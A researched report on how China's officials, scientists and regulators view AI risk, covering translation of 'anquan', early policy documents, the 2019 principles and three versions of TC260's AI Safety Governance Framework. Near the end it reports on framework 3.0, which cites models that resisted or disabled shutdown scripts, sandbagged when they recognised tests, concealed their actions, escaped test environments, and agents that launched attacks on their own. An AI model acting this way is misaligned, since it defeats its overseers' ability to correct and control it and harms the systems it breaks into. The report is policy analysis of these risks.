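# Chinese concern about AI risk and what contact with China's AI community could achieve

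## What does a reader need to know about China's AI sector and the word "safety"?

China is the chief competitor of the United States in advanced artificial intelligence, so how its companies build AI models and how its government regulates them affects people far outside the country. Since about 2020, some of China's most respected computer scientists have warned publicly that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) traces this concern from the scientists to a ministry committee's document in 2021 and a major Communist Party decision in 2024. Foreign observers disagree about how much of the concern is genuine and how much is diplomacy, and about whether contact with Chinese scientists and officials could reduce the danger. Much of the argument rests on Chinese texts and on the word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety"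 or "security".

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or with a biological weapon. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. For example, a tester might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens and count how many it answers.

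An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can run and modify it. Once copies are circulating, the developer cannot recall them, and a user with some skill can remove the safeguards. This matters for China because Chinese developers have released such models in quickly growing numbers, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*.

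Governments discuss these risks with each other in Track 1 dialogue. Track 2 dialogue is between unofficial experts, such as professors and retired officials, who can speak more freely but cannot commit their governments to anything.

### Who decides, who regulates and who builds

The Communist Party ranks above the Chinese state, and its top body, the Politburo, makes the largest decisions about AI under General Secretary Xi Jinping. The State Council, China's cabinet, carries them out through the ministries. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, a guide to the officials who matter for talks with Washington, singles out two men on the Politburo's Standing Committee, its inner circle. Cai Qi is Xi's chief of staff and sits on the Party commission that oversees the internet regulator. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, handles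 economic planning and science policy. Xi therefore tends to hear about AI's dangers and its economic promise from different people.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's internet regulator and main controller of online speech, and it also has the leading role in regulating data and AI. Companies have to register generative AI services with the CAC to offer them to the Chinese public, and developers of large language models have to complete a security assessment. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which may explain why sources disagree about whom the CAC answers to. Asia Society puts it under the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, while China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and censorship, puts it directly under the Propaganda Department.

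Several ministries share the remaining responsibilities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and its vice ministers have represented China at international AI safety summits. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, has gained influence over AI through its control of investment and infrastructure. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the others. Asia Society's main criticism is that none of these bodies combines expertise in frontier AI risk with authority across the government. It criticizes the US government for the same reason.

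The technical bodies sit below the ministries. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, drafts cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It also issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under MIIT. It plays a central part in setting standards, testing models and drawing up company safety pledges, according to *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies the field.

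Two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do research on frontier AI and its risks. Both belong, with CAICT, to CnAISDA, a network launched in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Beijing academy has been on the US government's export blacklist since 2025, which makes it an awkward partner for Americans. The circle is small, and its members hold several posts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

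Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (the developer of TikTok) are internet giants that build AI models alongside their other businesses, and Huawei makes telecoms equipment and AI chips as well as models. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are younger firms whose main business is AI models. Sheehan notes that Chinese executives are less eager than American ones to shape public debate about AI policy, and less able to. Their companies do help write the technical rules, however. A 2025 national standard on generative AI lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei, and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among its drafters. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the standard in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

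### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", meaning the prevention of accidents, and "security", meaning protection against threats. In official use those threats include political ones.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can be translated as either "safety" or "security", and English versions of Xi's speeches differ in which they use. At the Politburo's first two study sessions on AI, where an outside expert lectures the leaders and Xi then gives a speech, Xi called for AI to be *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) renders this as "secure, reliable, and controllable" in his October 2018 speech. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) renders it as "safety, reliability, and controllability of AI" in his April 2025 speech. Someone who compared only the English texts might conclude that Xi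 had worried about saboteurs in 2018 and about accidents in 2025. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints the Chinese wording beside an English version of the 2025 speech.

If the word is read as "secure", the sentence is a call for AI that foreign powers cannot sabotage or cut off, and that does not upset the political order at home. If it is read as "safe", the call is for AI that does not malfunction or escape its operators. The word "controllable" doesn't show which reading is meant, because it doesn't specify who should have control. Earlier in the 2025 speech, Xi said he wanted AI chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. Sheehan judges that for years the leaders' formula was mostly about national security and sovereign control, and had little to do with whether the systems were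 technically safe.

Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" from context, which is often mixed. The 2025 standard on generative AI came with its own English title, which uses "security". CSET's translators nevertheless wrote "safety" in most places, on the grounds that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. That choice is defensible, but it can mislead. The standard requires that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers be free of 31 listed risks, and, as China Media Project points out, the list opens with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. An English reader would not expect this from either word. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the sense is unclear, as does Jeffrey Ding in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a translation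 in his newsletter ChinAI. This is honest, but it leaves readers to work out the meaning.

The surrounding text sometimes helps show which meaning is intended. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee issued a decision on reform after a meeting known as the Third Plenum. The official English version of the CPC Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024) promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) called the same thing an "AI security supervision system". Sheehan noted that the clause appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while a separate section deals with the content that generative AI produces. He concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. His argument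 is good but limited, because the same sentence also promises to strengthen cybersecurity, and the clause names no particular AI danger. The official translators had trouble with the passage too. They translated *anquan* as "safety" for food, drugs and AI but as "security" in "cybersecurity", and for biological risks they used both words, "biosafety and biosecurity".

Analysts disagree about what AI *anquan* means in Chinese policy. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that Chinese officials used to use the term to mean ideological and political security, but that some recent documents use it much as Western researchers do. China Media Project responded in 2025 that the standards a model must meet before it can legally launch in China still prioritize the regime's political security. Both can be right, because they describe different documents.

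### Which texts carry weight

Chinese texts about AI differ greatly in authority. Party decisions and the top leader's speeches rank highest, above the law. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024), from a site that follows China's legislature, reports that the Party group leading the legislature's standing committee met the day after the Third Plenum to study the decision, and called for solid steps on the legislative tasks the decision had set. Party publishing houses then publish study guides that explain a decision to officials, such as CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. These guides rank close behind the decision itself.

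Laws and binding regulations come next, though even a high-ranking document can have little substance. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, it added a clause on AI that, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, created no new legal requirements.

Technical standards rank lower, but they can affect a company's daily work more than a law does, because the CAC relies on them when it decides whether to let a model onto the market. The AI Safety Governance Framework is weaker than a standard and is not binding, although Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become standards fairly quickly. Reports from think tanks such as CAICT show what advisers are telling the ministries. Personal opinions have the least authority, even when the person is eminent, advises the government or appears in a state newspaper.

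Foreign readers can easily mistake such an opinion for policy. China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, ran an article on the official AI Safety Governance Framework in which a researcher named Wang said the framework's higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term continuity of humankind". That phrase is Wang's own interpretation of a document without legal force, so it doesn't show that Beijing has made human survival a goal of its AI policy. Sheehan and Singer quote a similar opinion from Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote that version 2.0 of the framework had brought "existential risks" into policy, but they add that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

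A Chinese professor's warning about AI may still have reached people in power, since Sheehan points out that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on new policy. It is less clear how much such warnings influence officials. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a 2025 newsletter article, found that the government had grown more cautious about AI rules and suggested that many of the academic debates had little influence on the government.

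### Why the evidence is thin

Censorship shapes what Chinese researchers say publicly about AI. In November 2025 the Politburo held another study session on control of the internet, and CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) interprets Xi's remarks there as a sign that the Party still worries about its hold over online discussion. Chinese researchers know this and probably choose their words accordingly, though outsiders can't easily tell how much they leave out. A scientist who repeats Xi's phrase about safe and controllable AI reveals little, because the phrase is always permitted. Silence is equally hard to interpret. Outsiders can learn more from a specific technical claim or from criticism of Chinese companies by name.

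CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) reports that China's standards authorities have begun withholding the full texts of standards for months. By 19 December 2025, CSET's translators had found no public copy of two generative AI standards that China had finalised in April. The standard with the 31 risks appeared online in June 2025, two months after it was issued, and took effect that November. CSET's English translation is dated May 2026.

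Few foreigners read the originals in the meantime. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a technology podcast host who visited China in 2026 says that a large Chinese technology company had an AI agent read the American debate on AI safety and file a report on it every day. No American outlet, the host says, had covered the opening of an AI safety institute at one of China's top universities. This is one traveller's anecdote, but the delays in translation are consistent with it.

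Much of what reaches English readers about Chinese AI safety comes from Concordia AI. The contents page of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, shows the range of its work: regular briefings on Chinese policy, a yearly report on the state of the field, a platform that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and a forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held each July in Shanghai. Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risk with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Asia Society calls it the most active Track 2 connector between the Chinese and Western safety communities. So when several English-language articles agree about Chinese AI safety, they may all be relying on Concordia AI, which has an interest in there being a Chinese safety community worth talking to.

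None of this makes Concordia AI's reporting wrong. It also publishes unwelcome findings. In May 2026 it reported that safety against loss of control was stagnating in the models it tested, and it has noted that at some conferences, experts discussed frontier risks but political leaders hardly mentioned AI. An independent check would still be useful. The Carnegie Endowment, the think tank where Sheehan and Singer work, can provide only part of one, because Singer himself convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese experts.

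## What did China's early AI strategy documents say about risk?

China's first national strategy for AI was mainly a plan for growth, though it also contained the government's first outline of safety measures. The State Council issued this document, the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, on 20 July 2017. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, traces its urgency to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Two professors who had advised on the plan called the match a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), in *Full Translation*, published the whole plan in English within two weeks. The State Council set three deadlines:

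| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, and the ability to assess and control AI security |
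| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws, norms and policies |

By Ding's estimate, the 2020 target alone required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years.

The plan's survey of China's situation has one paragraph on risk, after longer ones on international competition, the economy and social policy. It lists disruption to employment, strain on legal and social theories, violations of privacy, and problems in international relations. It calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" but does not explain the phrase, which Xi used fifteen months later.

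The closing part of the plan is more specific. Officials were to work out who is liable when an AI system does harm, starting with self-driving cars and service robots, and to write an ethical code for developers. They were also to build a system for supervising AI security, with early warnings, certification and a shared platform for testing. This system was to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The plan also called for international study of "robot alienation", an undefined phrase that is the closest these passages come to discussing loss of control.

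The plan also welcomed uses of AI that many foreign critics consider dangerous. It said AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and would be irreplaceable in keeping society stable. It also called for the armed forces to adopt civilian AI quickly. The plan made the science ministry responsible for carrying it out. It told ministries to prepare rules, but placed no duties on the companies building AI.

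### How early readers interpreted the plan

Ding, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, translated Chinese policy texts, gathered statistics on both countries' AI sectors and talked to people who had consulted for Chinese companies and institutions. He wanted to correct several beliefs common abroad, and argued that China's AI planning predated the 2017 plan and did not run from the top down. The city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan, and ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. Triolo and Goodrich (2018), in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, likewise found that the big technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set any targets.

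Ding tested the belief that China was winning an AI race by building an index from hardware, data, research and the commercial sector. He estimated each country's share of the world total in all four, using stand-ins such as the number of mobile phone users for data, and then averaged the shares. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China led only in data, by 14.5 percentage points, and trailed by a combined 76 points in the other three. The two countries would have scored equally only if data had counted about five times as much as each of the others. Ding offered the index as a rough guess. Phone users look like a poor stand-in for the data behind today's language models, which learn largely from text, but correcting for that would hardly have helped China's score.

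Ding also disputed the belief that nobody in China discussed AI safety, although his figures show little contact with the Western discussion. The 2017 Asilomar conference in California, which produced a well-known list of principles for beneficial AI, had more than 150 attendees, only one of whom worked at a Chinese institution. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risk, had funded 37 safety researchers, none at a Chinese institution. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed its open letter against autonomous weapons, three were from Chinese institutions, all from one university in Hong Kong. These figures cover only participation in Western initiatives, so they don't show how much AI safety was discussed in Chinese.

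Ding found the beginnings of such a debate in a book that Tencent's research institute and academics from CAICT published in November 2017. One chapter discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. Speakers at the book's launch seminar disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of Tsinghua University's law school, thought people should embrace AI and not worry about it excessively, while Li Guobin, who headed an institute for communications law, wanted scholars to deal with the legal problems early. A state think tank's white paper on AI security, which DigiChina translated in part, also cites the Asilomar principles. Chinese specialists were evidently reading the Western texts even when they had not been invited to the meetings.

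Another chapter of the Tencent book gives a different reason to care about ethics. It urges China to go "from being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation, and presents leadership on ethics and safety as a way to seize the strategic high ground. The book is therefore evidence of both concern and ambition.

### Safety in a paper about standards

Of the early texts, the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* comes closest to today's technical worries. CSET's translation dates the Chinese original to 24 January 2018 and attributes it to an institute under the industry ministry. More than 30 organisations contributed, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel.

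Ding translated parts of the white paper for DigiChina, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, edited the translation. The white paper said that an AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions, and that these "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity". Its designers may be unable to predict the risks. The white paper added that a dangerous nuclear programme needs large facilities, whereas skilled people can build AI anywhere and its spread is hard to track. It proposed ensuring that a system's design goals agree with the interests and morals of most humans, so that the system makes fairly safe decisions even in unfamiliar conditions. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. The white paper also warned that government departments might misuse citizens' personal data, which was frank for a document of this kind.

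Safety was only one of the government's reasons for wanting standards. *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (Ding, Triolo and Sacks, 2018) lists several others. Companies earn royalties when a standard includes their patents, and common formats make it easier to pool data. Chinese officials also felt they had missed the chance to write the rules of the internet and did not want the same to happen with AI. The safety motive was itself partly commercial, because a well-publicized robot accident could turn the public against the technology.

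Ding and colleagues noted even then that Chinese standards work much like regulations, since authorities can audit companies against them. They also noted that most of the white paper's drafters came from private companies, and none from the kind of independent civil society groups that were leading the same discussions in the United States.

### The principles of 2019

Three Chinese bodies published ethical principles for AI within a month of each other in 2019. The dates and names below come from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* and from DigiChina, which translated the other two texts.

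| Text | Who issued it | Who endorsed it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 25 May | The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua and Peking universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, an industry and technology alliance | None |
| Joint pledge on self-discipline (draft), 31 May | The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which CAICT and other institutions had launched in 2017 | Nobody yet: the alliance was taking comments until 30 June | None |
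| Governance Principles, 17 June | An expert committee that the science ministry had set up in March | The committee's seven members | None |

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also lists Tencent and Baidu as part of the coalition behind the Beijing principles. Most of the big companies belonged to the industry alliance, but DigiChina could not tell whether they would all sign a final pledge.

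The Beijing principles go furthest on long-term risk. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting. The principles encourage continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). They also call for cooperation across regions and organisations "so as to avoid malicious AI race", without specifying who might be racing or what would make a race malicious. The industry alliance's draft is more practical. Its signatories would ensure that humans can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of "loss of system control".

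The science ministry's committee was vaguer. It promised to keep researching "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" but did not mention superintelligence, even though Zeng was a member. The document closer to the government was thus the more cautiously worded, which counts against reading the Beijing principles as official policy, although the academy that released them has state backing. Zeng presented the principles partly as an invitation to foreigners. He told Xinhua in *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) that they showed a "willingness to create a dialogue with the international society".

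Publishing AI principles was common worldwide at the time. According to a timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), Baidu's founder, Robin Li, discussed his company's principles twelve days before Google published its own in June 2018. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, released its principles three days before Beijing's. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of several jurisdictions, found that China's principles lacked legal enforcement, as did similar guidelines elsewhere. The lack of enforcement is therefore weak evidence that the Chinese authors in particular were insincere, though it does mean that anyone could endorse the principles without facing a legal penalty for breaking them.

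In September 2021 the science ministry's committee followed its principles with a code of ethics. Angshuman Kaushik, who summarised the code for the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, found it "quite mystifying" that a country with China's human rights record would issue one. Kaushik also pointed out that one of the code's stated aims was to carry out the 2017 development plan.

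### The early case for engagement

Researchers in Cambridge and Beijing argued in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) that much of the mistrust between China and the West over AI rested on correctable mistakes. Although they accepted that the two sides disagreed, they thought that misunderstandings did more of the damage than people supposed, and that the two sides could begin cooperating before they settled the deeper questions.

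One of their examples was China's social credit system. It was a patchwork of separate schemes, and most of the scores came from financial institutions, but Western writers often described it as a single score for every citizen. Even Ding's report, which was written to correct myths about China, made this mistake when it described a planned system that would constantly monitor each citizen and rank their trustworthiness.

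The 2017 plan was a second example. Creemers and colleagues translated its goal for 2030 as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, took this to mean that China would dominate the AI industries. Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* quotes the reply of Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, that China wanted to be a global centre and not "the" only one. Chinese has no articles, so the original wording doesn't show whether "a" or "the" is right. Fu's gentler reading is possible, and Schmidt's was certainly an exaggeration. But the plan's drafters also wrote of "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology" and building a first-mover advantage, so the translation was not the only reason foreigners saw a contest.

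ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also thought that Westerners underestimated Chinese concern for privacy. They noted that the Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to protect users' data. The ban is good evidence that the state restrains companies, but we can learn little from it about limits on the state itself. According to Ding, the same ministry was reportedly building the world's largest facial recognition database.

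The paper accepts that there are large differences in how the individual relates to society and the state, in how closely civilian, commercial and military work are linked, and in various areas of social policy. On autonomous weapons, for instance, China supported a ban on battlefield use but not on development, while the United States opposed any ban.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues held that people can agree on a practical rule for different reasons, much as Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights. They also pointed to earlier cases of experts influencing governments. Arms control specialists gave American and Soviet officials a shared understanding of the nuclear problem during the Cold War, and ecologists later helped countries coordinate their protection of the ozone layer. The paper cites the philosopher Wong's objection that rules everyone can accept may have very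 little content, and replies that a rule is sturdier when several traditions support it. That is true of a rule with some content, but everyone can agree to a phrase such as "safe and controllable" because each side interprets it differently.

Their proposals were modest: good translations of important documents, conferences that alternate between continents, joint research, and exchanges for young researchers. They knew of only one international fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance. They admitted that they had not worked out how academics would influence powerful states and companies that had little reason to cooperate. Zeng co-wrote the paper, and it uses the Beijing principles as evidence of common ground, so the principles and the paper are not independent signs of Chinese interest in cooperation.

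### Which readings held up

By 2020 a reader could conclude from these texts that some well-placed Chinese scientists and company researchers knew the Western arguments about long-term risk, took them seriously enough to repeat them, and had state-backed institutions behind them when they did. Ding was right that this discussion existed, contrary to what others had said. The texts could not show that the government would spend money or slow a product down because of these risks. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that works on extinction risk, still cites the 2017 plan. But the plan is weak evidence of concern about extinction risk, since its drafters were thinking mainly of jobs, privacy, national security and social order.

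Ding, Triolo and Sacks were right to watch China's AI standards. The 2025 standard on generative AI sets numerical pass marks, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) takes as a sign that regulators are willing to impose measurable safety requirements. The same paper describes the CAC's interim measures as China's first comprehensive regulation of public generative AI services. With these rules in place, the government could fairly say it had met the plan's 2025 goal of initial regulation and security assessment.

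The first binding rules dealt with online information rather than the danger Zeng had raised, and superintelligence remained a subject for further study. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) reports that the CAC published guidance on the algorithms of internet services at about the time of the science ministry's code of ethics, and that a regulation on AI-generated text, audio and video followed, with a ban on "fake news". The science ministry had led the 2017 plan and set up the committee behind the 2019 principles, but influence settled with other parts of the government. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* now directs Americans to the CAC for talks on testing frontier models and to the planning agency for talks on AI policy in general. Some individuals kept their influence, including Zhou Bowen, who sat on the committee as an employee of the online retailer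 JD.com and now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Shared language has not led to shared rules as readily as hoped. In November 2022 the foreign ministry submitted a paper on AI ethics in Geneva. According to ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, it discussed fairness and privacy in terms an American organisation could have used. But the diplomats also wanted each country to regulate AI according to its "national conditions", and they condemned the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development, a complaint evidently aimed at Washington. Three years earlier, Zeng's principles had instead used "malicious" to describe a race that everyone should avoid.

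## Which AI risks does the Chinese government name today?

Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese officials moved from general promises of "controllable" AI to naming specific ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. TC260, the standards committee, now lists as risks models that deceive their testers or refuse to shut down, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. The law has changed much less. Binding rules on AI still deal mainly with online content and user protection, and they require developers to do almost nothing specifically about catastrophic risk.

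### What the leaders have said

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Most of it is diplomacy, such as the principles that every country should have an equal right to develop AI and that nobody should form exclusive blocs to hold others back. But it also includes requests that developers always keep AI under human control and that governments work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. In September 2024, TC260 issued the first AI Safety Governance Framework and listed carrying out the initiative as one of the framework's purposes, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European project that follows Chinese standards.

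In its Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the Party brought AI safety into its domestic programme and promised oversight, but named no particular danger. Officials were a little more specific in early 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reported that Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. In an essay on national security from the same months, summarised in *AI Safety in China*, an official wrote that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation and global power structures.

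At the Politburo's study session in April 2025, Xi spoke of risks and challenges that China had not met before. He asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but spent most of the speech on chips, software, talent and the use of AI in industry. When Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai three months later, he argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China published at the same event, calls for risk assessments, sharing information about threats and research into making AI easier to interpret. It also contains a good deal on infrastructure, data and helping poorer countries adopt AI.

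The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) strike the same balance. They call for better laws, rules of use and ethical norms for AI, but in a passage about spreading AI through the economy and seizing the "commanding heights" of its industrial use. Elsewhere they list AI with biology, nuclear technology and space as fields in which China should strengthen its national security.

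Xi went further in 2026, when he named loss of control as a risk specific to AI in his WAIC speech on 17 July. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech knew of no earlier occasion on which he had done so, though the *Forum* notes that he had warned about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. He also told the conference that AI should "always remain under human control", but the 2023 initiative contains nearly the same words.

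DigiChina was less sure what Xi meant by his remark. A Party leader might fear that companies, foreigners or unruly users will control AI, which is different from fearing that nobody will. Its best clue was Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), because an inherent risk would be a flaw in the model's own design. TC260 uses the same two terms as headings in its framework, and under "inherent" it lists problems such as unreliable safeguards and unexplainable outputs. Xi or his speechwriters had probably taken the terms from the technical specialists. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that he meant AI that nobody controls.

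On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. On 13 September, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chen was writing about *anquan* in the sense of security, where the danger comes from abroad and the remedy is a stronger defence.

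On 14 September TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework. The same day, the foreign ministry rejected a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay on AI's dangers also described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) calls the response from the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, a sharp rebuke. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dismissed the idea of slowing development as "fearmongering". The framework and the rebuke are compatible, because Beijing accepts that the risks exist but refuses a slowdown proposed by an American company that treats China as the adversary.

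### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has issued the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, during China's national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided all three versions, but different bodies drafted them. TC260 led work on version 1.0 and gathered input from companies and researchers, according to Geopolitechs. The national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, organised work on version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba, Huawei, leading laboratories and universities in the acknowledgements. TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technical support centre for version 3.0, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

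CNCERT, the academy and the support centre all belong to the CAC's system, so the framework is good evidence of how the internet regulator and its advisers think. It is weaker evidence of how the planning agency or the industry ministry think, since both have more to gain from fast growth.

| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control | Adds a principle of "preventing loss of control", and emergency stops | Describes models that reportedly resisted shutdown, hid abilities or broke out of tests |
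| Biological and other weapons | AI could help malicious actors obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons knowledge | Names terrorists as possible users; proposes removing sensitive training data | Calls for research on shared norms against "catastrophic risks" |
| Cyber misuse | AI could automate attacks and find vulnerabilities | Warns that criminals could train "malicious models" | Has its own section, which includes attacks that an AI agent begins without orders |
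| Open-weight release | No substantial discussion | Flaws spread to models built on open ones; criminals can misuse them | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Self-accelerating AI | Mentions self-replication only | Intelligence might make a sudden, unexpected "leap" | AI already shows signs of improving itself, perhaps beyond human foresight and control |

The treatment of loss of control has changed most. Version 1.0 listed it among the ethical risks, as a distant possibility that the drafters said they could not rule out. Version 2.0 described the scenario in more detail and included practical measures. Sheehan and Singer point to "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and to a principle that humans should keep the final decision. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said the drafters meant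 to guard against threats to human survival.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes some of this behaviour as having already happened. A boxed passage gives three cases, citing industry reports. Some models refused to shut down when a user ordered them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done. Still others exploited weaknesses in a test environment to escape it and break into real systems. The framework doesn't name the models or their developers.

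They also move this behaviour to the inherent risks of models, next to made-up answers and vulnerability to malicious prompts, but still list an escape from human control as a possible secondary risk. An engineer can measure and try to fix a model's tendency to deceive its testers, which is harder to do with "self-awareness". The change brings the framework closer to how safety researchers elsewhere describe the problem.

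Version 2.0 was the important step on weapons, warning that extremists could gain access to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that training a modern model means feeding it such knowledge. One proposed remedy, keeping sensitive material out of the training data, would only partly address the danger described. The drafters were worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers, and filtering the training data doesn't affect which documents it can look up.

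Other parts of the state have been less thorough. China's arms control white paper of late 2025 warned about AI combined with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI noted that the paper left out other AI-driven weapons risks, as well as cyberattacks. The CAC's 2026 warning about biology fills part of that gap.

The cyber section of version 3.0 begins with the familiar worry that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks by giving orders in plain language. It adds that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail. It then describes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which has a legitimate goal but decides for itself that an attack is the way to reach it. In a severe case, the section warns, this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. It cites tests in which advanced models completed multi-step attacks and broke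 through the test environment's limits.

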